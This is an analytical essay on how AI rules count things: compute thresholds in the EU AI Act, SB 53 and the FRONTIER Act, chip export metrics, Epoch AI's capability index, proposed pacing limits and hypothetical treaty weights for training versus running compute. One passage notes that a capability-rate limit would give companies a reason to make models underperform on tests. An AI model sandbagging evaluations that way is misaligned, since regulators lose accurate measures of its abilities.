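Rules on artificial intelligence already contain measures that, like methane's weight, put unlike things on one scale. Laws in Europe and the United States single out models for extra oversight based on the total computation used to train them. American export rules reduce a chip to one or two numbers before officials decide whether a company may sell it to China. Researchers combine dozens of tests into one score for a model, and a draft American bill would let officials limit how fast models improve. For each of these measures, somebody has to decide what to count and what to ignore.

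### Counting the arithmetic of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. As a rule of thumb, each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training compute is therefore

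$$C\approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about $9\times10^{24}$ operations on 15 trillion tokens and slightly more than $10^{25}$ on 17 trillion.

That small difference matters in the European Union. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across society, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

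California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts the compute used to modify a model later. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. If it also earns more than $500 million a year, it must publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this framework as covering independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident response. The law addresses catastrophes that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with such laws.

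The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would use the same compute threshold as California. The table gives the bill's terms as of July 2026, taken from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | None | The European Commission |
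| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | $10^{26}$ | Two higher tiers, which start at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years | A new Commerce Department official, who could only raise it |

### What the count leaves out

These totals give every operation a weight of one, so an operation spent learning from film reviews counts as much as one spent learning from virus genomes. They also don't measure the quality of the data or the training method, and they exclude the computing power used to run the finished model. As a result, they don't reflect the ability a model gains by reasoning for longer before it answers.

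A model's training total also depends on how it is designed and trained. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, but its training total may include little of the computing that produced that ability.

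Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects more broadly that a single model is the wrong thing to regulate. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so each model could fall below a threshold while the whole system is more capable than any of its parts.

The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers partly answer this objection, because they add up what a company and its affiliates spend on developing AI across all their projects. But a dollar of spending is an even cruder unit than an operation, since it counts the same whether it pays for a translation tool or a model that can break into computers. Revenue tests measure the size of the business and hardly measure risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up with a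 dangerous model and no customers would not be covered, though it would still count as a frontier developer under the state laws.

### Which way should a threshold move?

Methane's weight changes when scientists learn more about the atmosphere. A compute threshold goes out of date faster, and two trends have opposite effects on where it should be set.

Better algorithms are an argument for lowering California's compute threshold. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would take an eighth as many two years later, about $1.25\times10^{25}$. The new model would then fall below the threshold despite being as capable as one the threshold had covered.

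One argument for raising the threshold is that as chips get faster and cheaper, more companies can afford $10^{25}$ operations, including companies whose models are well behind the best. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

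Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as possible reasons. It doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, which depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models of the day has to rise. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them suits the second aim much better than the first, although according to the summary, the thresholds should reach developers whose work presents catastrophic risk.

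Interests affect this debate, as they do the debate over methane. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. But support for a change doesn't prove a commercial motive. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

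In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and kept only the yearly advice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape the law for years.

### The case for a crude count

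Defenders of compute thresholds know that training compute is a crude measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, with danger to be judged through later tests.

One advantage of a training-compute threshold is that officials can apply it before training ends, whereas a test of what the model can do has to wait until there is a model to test. Suppose a company plans a training run of $10^{26}$ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 40 percent of its top speed, each chip performs around $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, so the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. That would occupy 10,000 chips for more than nine months and cost about $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A run this large has to be planned, so the company knows roughly what the total will be before it starts.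 The FRONTIER Act accordingly covers developers that have only begun training.

Training operations are also easy to count, and the count is fairly easy to check. An auditor can calculate it from the number of parameters and tokens, and again from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. If the two results differ by a factor of five, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something. Neither calculation requires judging which abilities are dangerous.

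This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must write a safety framework or report an incident. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it may never get the closer look. The European rule partly fixes this, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities and number of users, but SB 53 covers no model below its threshold. A crude measure like compute is also harder to defend when crossing the threshold leads to a ban, as the American chip rules show.

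### A chip's performance in one number

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per number}$$

Chips can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers gives a chip about the same rating whichever format its maker advertises. Under training thresholds, however, an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

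The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and has a TPP of 2,368. By this measure an H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100.

Nvidia chose that figure with the rules in mind. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Under the new rules, controls on a chip as dense as the H20 began at a TPP of 2,400, about 1 percent above the H20's rating.

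But the formula had no term for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and the H20 had more bandwidth than the H100. Bandwidth matters most when people run a model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token of an answer. For a single user, this takes far longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. An H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so it needs

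$$\frac{70\times10^{9}}{4\times10^{12}}=0.0175\text{ seconds}$$

to read them all. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes less than a thousandth of a second. If a chip serves 300 people at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but it must do the arithmetic 300 times. The slower of the two steps sets the pace:

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
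| TPP | 2,368 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Milliseconds per token, one user | 17.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Milliseconds per token, 300 users at once | 142 | 21 | 21 |

The H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100 when serving one user, but almost seven times slower when serving 300. Both figures are best cases that ignore the memory each conversation takes up. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip must read each one's stored context separately. TPP is therefore a fair guide to a chip's value for training or for answering short questions from many users, but a poor guide to its value for giving long answers to a few. A chip's strength depends on its use, much as methane's weight depends on the time horizon.

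In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or connection bandwidth. This in effect added bandwidth to the export rule's formula, which had left it out. That summer the government changed course and said it would grant licences.

A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 added memory bandwidth to the published criteria. Officials had generally presumed they would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China, but the rule let them consider each case on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, although its TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800 for the strictest controls. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second.

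The 2026 rule limits each of the two measures separately, so a chip can't make up for too much bandwidth by being slow at arithmetic. This closes the gap that had let the H20 through. But the limits are loose enough to admit much better chips than the H20, and they fall just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6 trillion. Officials seem to have decided which products they were willing to let companies sell and then set the limits to fit. Adding a missing term makes a measure more accurate, but whether the policy gets stricter still depends on where officials set the limit.

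### One score from many tests

A regulator that cares about what models can do might prefer to measure their abilities directly. This is difficult because a model has many abilities, and the tests of them use different scales and go out of date. The best new models score close to 100 percent on the old tests, and older models have no scores on the newest ones.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. It assumes that model $m$'s score on test $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

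$$\text{score}_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests. The scale is a convention, which Epoch AI set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

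Suppose a coding test and a biology test both have a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.1. One model scores 73 percent in coding and 50 percent in biology, and another has the reverse scores. Both get an index of about 145, though a government worried about biological weapons would want to treat them very differently. If the index included nine more coding tests like the first and no more biology tests, the model that is better at coding would come out well ahead. Coding would then count ten times as much as biology because more coding tests were available, without anyone having decided that it matters that much more.

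The index is still useful for following overall progress, because abilities tend to rise together and one unusual result hardly moves the score. But its zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130, and adding two models' scores gives a meaningless number, whereas amounts of training compute can be added.

What an index counts also affects who seems to be ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. Using general benchmark scores, Raschka put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind in early December. Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) and found a gap about twice as large in October.

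The two estimates are seven weeks apart and use different methods, so the choice of subject may not explain the whole difference. But that choice could still decide which developers a rule covers. A law that applied to every model less than five months behind the best would cover the leading open model if it used a general index, but might well not if it used a cybersecurity index. A company that wanted looser rules for open models could cite the cybersecurity figure, while one that wanted to show open models were catching up could cite the general one.

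### Limits on the pace of progress

Compute thresholds and indexes mostly determine which models get attention. A limit on the pace of progress would go further, because a company could break the law simply by improving its models too quickly. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability.

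The SAFE AI Act would give an American agency power over the pace. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its draft text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In an earlier statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs' office said that states could adopt stronger protections and that the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text.

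The key provision concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that CAISI could require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". The quoted passage gives no maximum rate and names no measure of capability, so someone would have to settle both before CAISI could enforce a limit. Two rival bills avoid this problem. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

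A limit on inputs would be easier to check, for the same reasons that a compute threshold is, but it would control capability only loosely. Suppose a company may at most double its training compute each year. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the company would progress as if its compute had grown 5.7-fold a year with unchanged algorithms. Even if its compute stayed the same, the equivalent growth would be 2.8-fold. CAISI could tighten the limit to allow for this, but it would need a current estimate of how fast algorithms were improving, and the companies it regulated would hold much of the evidence.

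Limiting capabilities directly would avoid that problem but create others. A limit of 10 points a year on Epoch AI's scale would have lengthened the time between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 from about 14 months to two years. A company could stay within such a limit by making no progress in most subjects and a very large advance in cybersecurity, as a country can meet a combined target for gases by cutting one and emitting more of another. The company would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. Because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results come in, a model could move above or below the limit after its release unless the law fixed one version of the index.

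The limit would also need a baseline. If each company could gain 10 points a year on its own last model, a company at 160 would stay 20 points ahead of one at 140 as long as both used their full allowance. This baseline would grandfather in existing leads, and a newcomer with no earlier model would have no allowance. Measuring everyone against the best existing model would let the others catch up, but it would slow only the leader. Lifland and colleagues' definition doesn't require measuring a rate, because it sets a date for reaching a level of capability, but officials would still have to agree on how to recognise that level.

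There would be some time to work on these measures. Hashim and colleagues say most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. They consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given result would fall by nearly four fifths in those 18 months, so any figure for inputs that Congress wrote into the law now would be badly out of date when it took effect.

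The requirement for human oversight needs its own unit of measurement. Hashim and colleagues think the requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An official might try to enforce the requirement by measuring the share of changes to a model's code that a person had approved. By that measure, an engineer who approves 500 changes a day without reading them provides far more oversight than one who studies five before approving them.

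## What carries over to a negotiated AI weight

Most AI rules apply a threshold to one model or one chip at a time, so officials rarely have to add up unlike things. If governments wanted to divide a worldwide limit among themselves, they would have to add computing used to train new models to computing used to run finished ones. They would need a weight, much like methane's, to set how much a unit of one counts compared with a unit of the other.

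### What researchers have proposed

AI has no accepted equivalent of a tonne of greenhouse gas, as ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* points out. The closest published proposal borrows from carbon trading. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that regulators cap the computing used in high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it. Independent evaluations would inform a "risk multiplier" for each developer. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, for example, would need four times as many permits for the same training run as one with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5.

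Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes the idea from banking, where riskier assets count for more when regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold. Mehta's measure covers AI systems that companies use internally:

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R$$

Here $C$ is the model's effective training compute, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.1 scores 10. So does a model with 20 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 1.

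Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems at the time. If a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous, an older model's score can halve even though the model is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this suitable for tracking risk across the industry, but it creates a moving baseline, like the one in GWP*.

Other proposals weight different things. Watson's *Beyond Compute* would add factors such as groups of cooperating agents and the software built around a model. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances that reward companies for using less computing and energy, so its aim is efficiency rather than safety.

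Proposals for AI treaties mostly use thresholds instead of weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The thresholds at which those four would ban training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Even a threshold can depend on a weight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban groups of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored sites. Other chips have to be converted into H100s, and the limit would allow 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips if the conversion used arithmetic speed but only 13 if it used memory bandwidth.

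### Two states and three sets of weights

None of these schemes provides a weight for dividing a limit between countries, so this example is invented. State A uses 80 units of computing a year to train models and 20 to run them, while State B uses 30 to train them and 70 to run them. Their agreement gives each state half of the combined weighted total.

| Weight of training | Weight of running | A's total | B's total | A's share | What A must do | What B must do |
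|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.2 | 84 | 44 | 66% | Cut by 24% | Nothing; may grow by 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 85 | 41% | Nothing; may grow by 21% | Cut by 15% |

Each state has a respectable argument for the weights that suit it. A can say that models harm people when they are running, through fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs. B can say that training creates new dangerous abilities, and that running an existing model more often only spreads abilities that people already have.

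The two states could also agree about all the harms and still choose different weights, because they could count harm over different periods. *CENTRY* (2026), which sets out a method for regulating AI risk, defines that risk as expected harm "over a specified time horizon". Suppose both states accept that a unit of training causes one unit of harm every year, because people keep using the model, and that a unit of running causes five units of harm once. Over 5 years, training and running count equally. Over 25 years, a unit of running counts for a fifth as much as a unit of training, and over 2.5 years it counts for twice as much. These are the three sets of weights in the table, and they differ only because of the horizon.

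In this version, training resembles CO2 and running resembles methane. There is some basis for this, since Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a dangerous model exists, a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. But people abandon old models for better ones, and a single use of a model could do permanent harm, such as by helping someone make a pathogen. Governments would therefore argue about how long the effects last as well as the horizon.

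Published proposals include both extremes. Christoph's permits cover only training, which would put 73 percent of the burden on A. Papernotes' *AI Cap-and-Trade* summarizes a paper by Bornstein and Bedi as proposing allowances that cover only running, which would put 78 percent on B.

### Counting only growth

Now suppose the agreement gives training and running equal weight but counts only growth since a base year. Both states use 100 units today. In the base year, A also used 100 units and B used 40, so A's growth is zero and B's is 60. If each state may add 10 units to its base-year level, A may use 110 units, and B must halve its computing to 50. A's allowance is more than twice B's, although both use the same amount now. Critics of some methane targets object to the same kind of grandfathering.

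For methane, counting growth at least has a physical justification, because steady emissions add little further warming. Steady training, however, can keep producing more capable models as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. If that continued for three years, A's steady 100 units would achieve what would have taken between 800 and 21,600 units at the start, yet its official growth would be zero. Counting growth makes more sense for running models, since a state that runs the same models the same amount each year is closer to a farmer with a steady herd.

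A fixed limit can also favour whoever came first. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban new training above $10^{24}$ operations. Barnett explains that people could still run existing models under such a treaty, including some that took more than that to train. A newcomer could not train a model that large, though it could download one such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations. It could not download the leading companies' closed models. However, Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead in AI among their proposal's drawbacks.

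### How AI differs from greenhouse gases

The methane dispute shows that a weight that looks technical can determine who must cut emissions. Several differences between greenhouse gases and AI affect how far this lesson applies.

The parties to the methane dispute broadly agree on the physical facts, such as how long methane lasts and how much energy it traps, so most of the range between 4.7 and 82.5 comes from identifiable choices. An AI weight has no comparable physical basis. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that there is little historical data and a huge number of possible accidents and misuses. The warning is therefore stronger for AI, because a government could present a self-serving weight as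 one more uncertain estimate, and its rivals would struggle to prove it wrong.

Existing research offers a partial basis for setting the weight by ability, but not by harm. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites research finding that most individual techniques can shift up to one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and running without changing performance. But extra running compute doesn't help if the task is too hard for the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a system's ability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and running compute. A tenfold increase in either then adds the same amount from any starting point, which may be reasonable for one system. The formula doesn't work for a national total, because adding two systems' logarithms doesn't give the logarithm of their combined compute.

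The ability to swap training for running creates a loophole. At weights of 1 and 0.2, State A could move 40 units from training to running and lower its official total from 84 to 52 without giving up any computing. The ozone treaty had a similar gap. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, so companies adopted them in place of the banned gases. But HFCs warm the planet strongly, and governments added them to the treaty only in 2016, as *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts. Developers may be able to switch faster than the chemical industry did. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. This difference also strengthens the warning.

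A unit of compute also yields more ability each year, though nobody knows exactly how much more. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. At those rates, the ability from a unit of compute would rise by a third in four weeks to three months. Methane's official weight took 18 years to rise that much, between the IPCC's 1995 and 2013 reports.

The speed of algorithmic progress is hard to pin down, partly because it depends on what one measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's capability index, found yearly gains of between 0.1 and 1.6 capability units for the same amount of training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach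 a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They conclude that progress can look exponential against one older algorithm and be zero against another. A treaty that adjusted its weights for progress would therefore need to specify a reference algorithm. Since the gains are larger in big training runs, a unit of compute in one huge run should probably count for more than a unit in many small ones.

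All this makes the warning much stronger for the level of a limit. It matters less for how two states share the limit, because their shares depend only on the ratio between the two weights. If a unit of training and a unit of running both became three times as productive, A would still carry 66 percent in the table's second row. The ratio would change if progress favoured one over the other, as it did when developers learned to make models reason for longer.

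Harms from AI may not add up either. Two tonnes of methane cause about twice as much warming as one, wherever farmers emit them. But Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so a state with 1 percent of the world's weighted computing could do most of the damage if it obtained one dangerous model. This is a reason to ban certain models outright, which weakens the comparison with methane, because relative weights matter less for models that nobody is allowed to build. Governments would still need to be more suspicious of any weight that did survive in a treaty, since even a low total could not show that they were safe.

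Two differences weaken the warning. Companies already meter and bill for computing, as Christoph points out, whereas governments mostly estimate the methane from cattle. A treaty could also begin with two powers that negotiate their limits and weights together. If a weight hurt one of them, that power could ask for a looser limit in return, as Norway could have done under Kyoto.

Compute is still not simple to count, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in the count create loopholes. Suppose a developer spends $10^{24}$ operations training a small model on the answers of a large model that took $10^{26}$. Metering can't settle whether the small model's total should include the large model's training. Under the method in Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, it does, which makes the total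 101 times as high.

### Remedies from the climate record

Separate limits on training and running AI models would remove the need to weight one against the other, as split-gas targets do for methane and CO2. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second for running it. At that speed, hardware would take 116 days to perform all the operations the training limit allows.

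But someone still has to choose how strict each limit is. If States A and B could each use at most 50 units for training and 50 for running, A would have to give up 30 units of training and B 20 units of running. Without a weight, neither could easily tell whether that was fair. Separate limits also leave room for substitution between training and running. Ord considers keeping a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for ordinary models and setting a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. In effect, that would weight the reasoning models' training 100 times as heavily. Barnett adds that future methods might make training and running harder to tell apart, and then officials would have to decide which limit applied.

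Another remedy is to report under two metrics. Mehta wants companies to publish a risk score from their own assumptions next to one from standard tables, so that outsiders can see any gap. Banking rules go further and don't let a bank's own models lower its risk-weighted total below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Under a treaty, states would do better still to publish their training and running compute separately, since anyone could then apply any weight. The main obstacle is secrecy, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to include military data centres. Negotiators would also still have to pick one metric for enforcement, because a state could exceed a limit under one and not the other.

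Negotiators could instead fix the weights until an agreed date and revise them only then, as Kyoto's members did between commitment periods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a similar pattern for compute limits. They would stay fixed for an initial period, and then a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing them.

Choosing the length of the period is difficult. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an error range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over two years, that range implies anything from a 3-fold to a 40-fold improvement, so even a schedule that lowered the limit automatically could be badly wrong. Mehta would review the measures every year and allow emergency revisions, but frequent revision makes the rules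 less certain for companies and gives lobbyists more chances to influence them. Finke also expects developers to prepare for the expiry date if they think a limit will lapse.

Researchers also disagree about whether to revise thresholds up or down. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield wants the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time, while Barnett wants a threshold for banning dangerous models to fall. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. A treaty that sets a date for revising its threshold without stating what the threshold is for would only postpone this disagreement.

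If the weights change, governments can recalculate the baselines. Suppose A and B each promise to cut their weighted total by 25 percent at weights of 1 and 0.2, which limits A to 63 and B to 33. The weight of running then rises from 0.2 to 1, and both totals before any cuts become 100. If the old limits stand, A must cut by 37 percent and B by 67 percent. If governments recalculate the baselines, both limits become 75 and each state still must cut by 25 percent.

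Recalculation keeps the original bargain, but it requires reliable old records that separate training from running. A state without them could choose past figures that suit it. Recalculating percentages also doesn't keep the treaty safe, because 75 units may produce far more ability than they did in the base year.

Governments could also publish each party's burden under rival weights before choosing one, as the first table does for A and B. New York's change of accounting method shows how much a new rule can alter a total without any change in emissions. Publishing the figures could make every delegation fight for the weight that favours it, and vagueness sometimes helps governments agree. But powerful states would calculate the figures anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage states with fewer analysts. A more serious problem is that a table of current use does not show future burdens.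 If B plans to build a large training programme, for example, a low weight on running would become less attractive to it.

Finally, experts could estimate the effects while governments openly make the value judgments. A scientific panel might report how well extra computing power for running a model substitutes for training, how fast algorithms are improving, and how uncertain both estimates are. Governments would then choose the time horizon and decide how much unemployment counts compared with a cyberattack or a pandemic. This split makes sense because, as Finke points out, states may weigh such risks differently from an expert council and see its binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

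The split is less clean in practice. Experts make value judgements when they decide which harms to model, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies the treaty would limit. Governments can also steer the answer by how they frame the question, as New Zealand's did when it asked its panel how to hold methane's warming steady but not whether to do so. Publishing the panel's instructions with its answer would help readers see which choices the scientists had made and which governments had made for them.

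### The case for a rough weight now

These remedies all take time, and there is a serious argument for adopting a weight before they are complete. The 100-year weight began as an illustration with an arbitrary horizon, yet it has given governments a common unit since Kyoto in 1997. According to the early cost estimate for climate policy, including the other gases saved far more than perfecting their weights would have. If AI is similar, a treaty that counts the running of AI systems, even at a poor weight, would be much better than one that leaves it out until researchers agree.

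Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The European Union at first issued too many permits in its carbon market, and their price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47 percent. But the market mostly covers CO2, so its record is much stronger evidence for starting with an imperfect price than for using a rough weight between unlike things.

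Delay may also do more harm with AI than it did with methane. The International AI Safety Report estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, so it would grow about 125-fold during three years of talks. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. A good weight agreed after those events may have little left to govern.

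The strongest reply is that rough weights tend to last, as GWP100 has. If an early weight favoured State A, that state could defend it by arguing that a change would be disruptive. The cost estimates for methane may not carry over either, since they come from models in which the physics is known and the plausible weights differ by a limited factor. An AI weight might start out wrong by a factor of 100 and become less accurate every month. Agreeing early also doesn't guarantee acting early. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, came into force only in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption (United Nations, 1997).

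How rough a weight can be depends on its use. If governments used it to divide the cost of inspections, an error would make some of them overpay, and the bill could be corrected later. An error in a rule about which models a state may build could be permanent, so a strict limit on each model seems safer for that purpose than a weighted total that lets a state trade one danger for another. An early weight for sharing costs therefore looks worth having, provided that states also report the raw amounts and that the weight expires unless they renew it. Whoever gains from the weight would then have to argue for keeping it. But if the weight hurt State A, expiry would give it a reason to block renewal, so the treaty would need to specify in advance which rule applies if talks fail.
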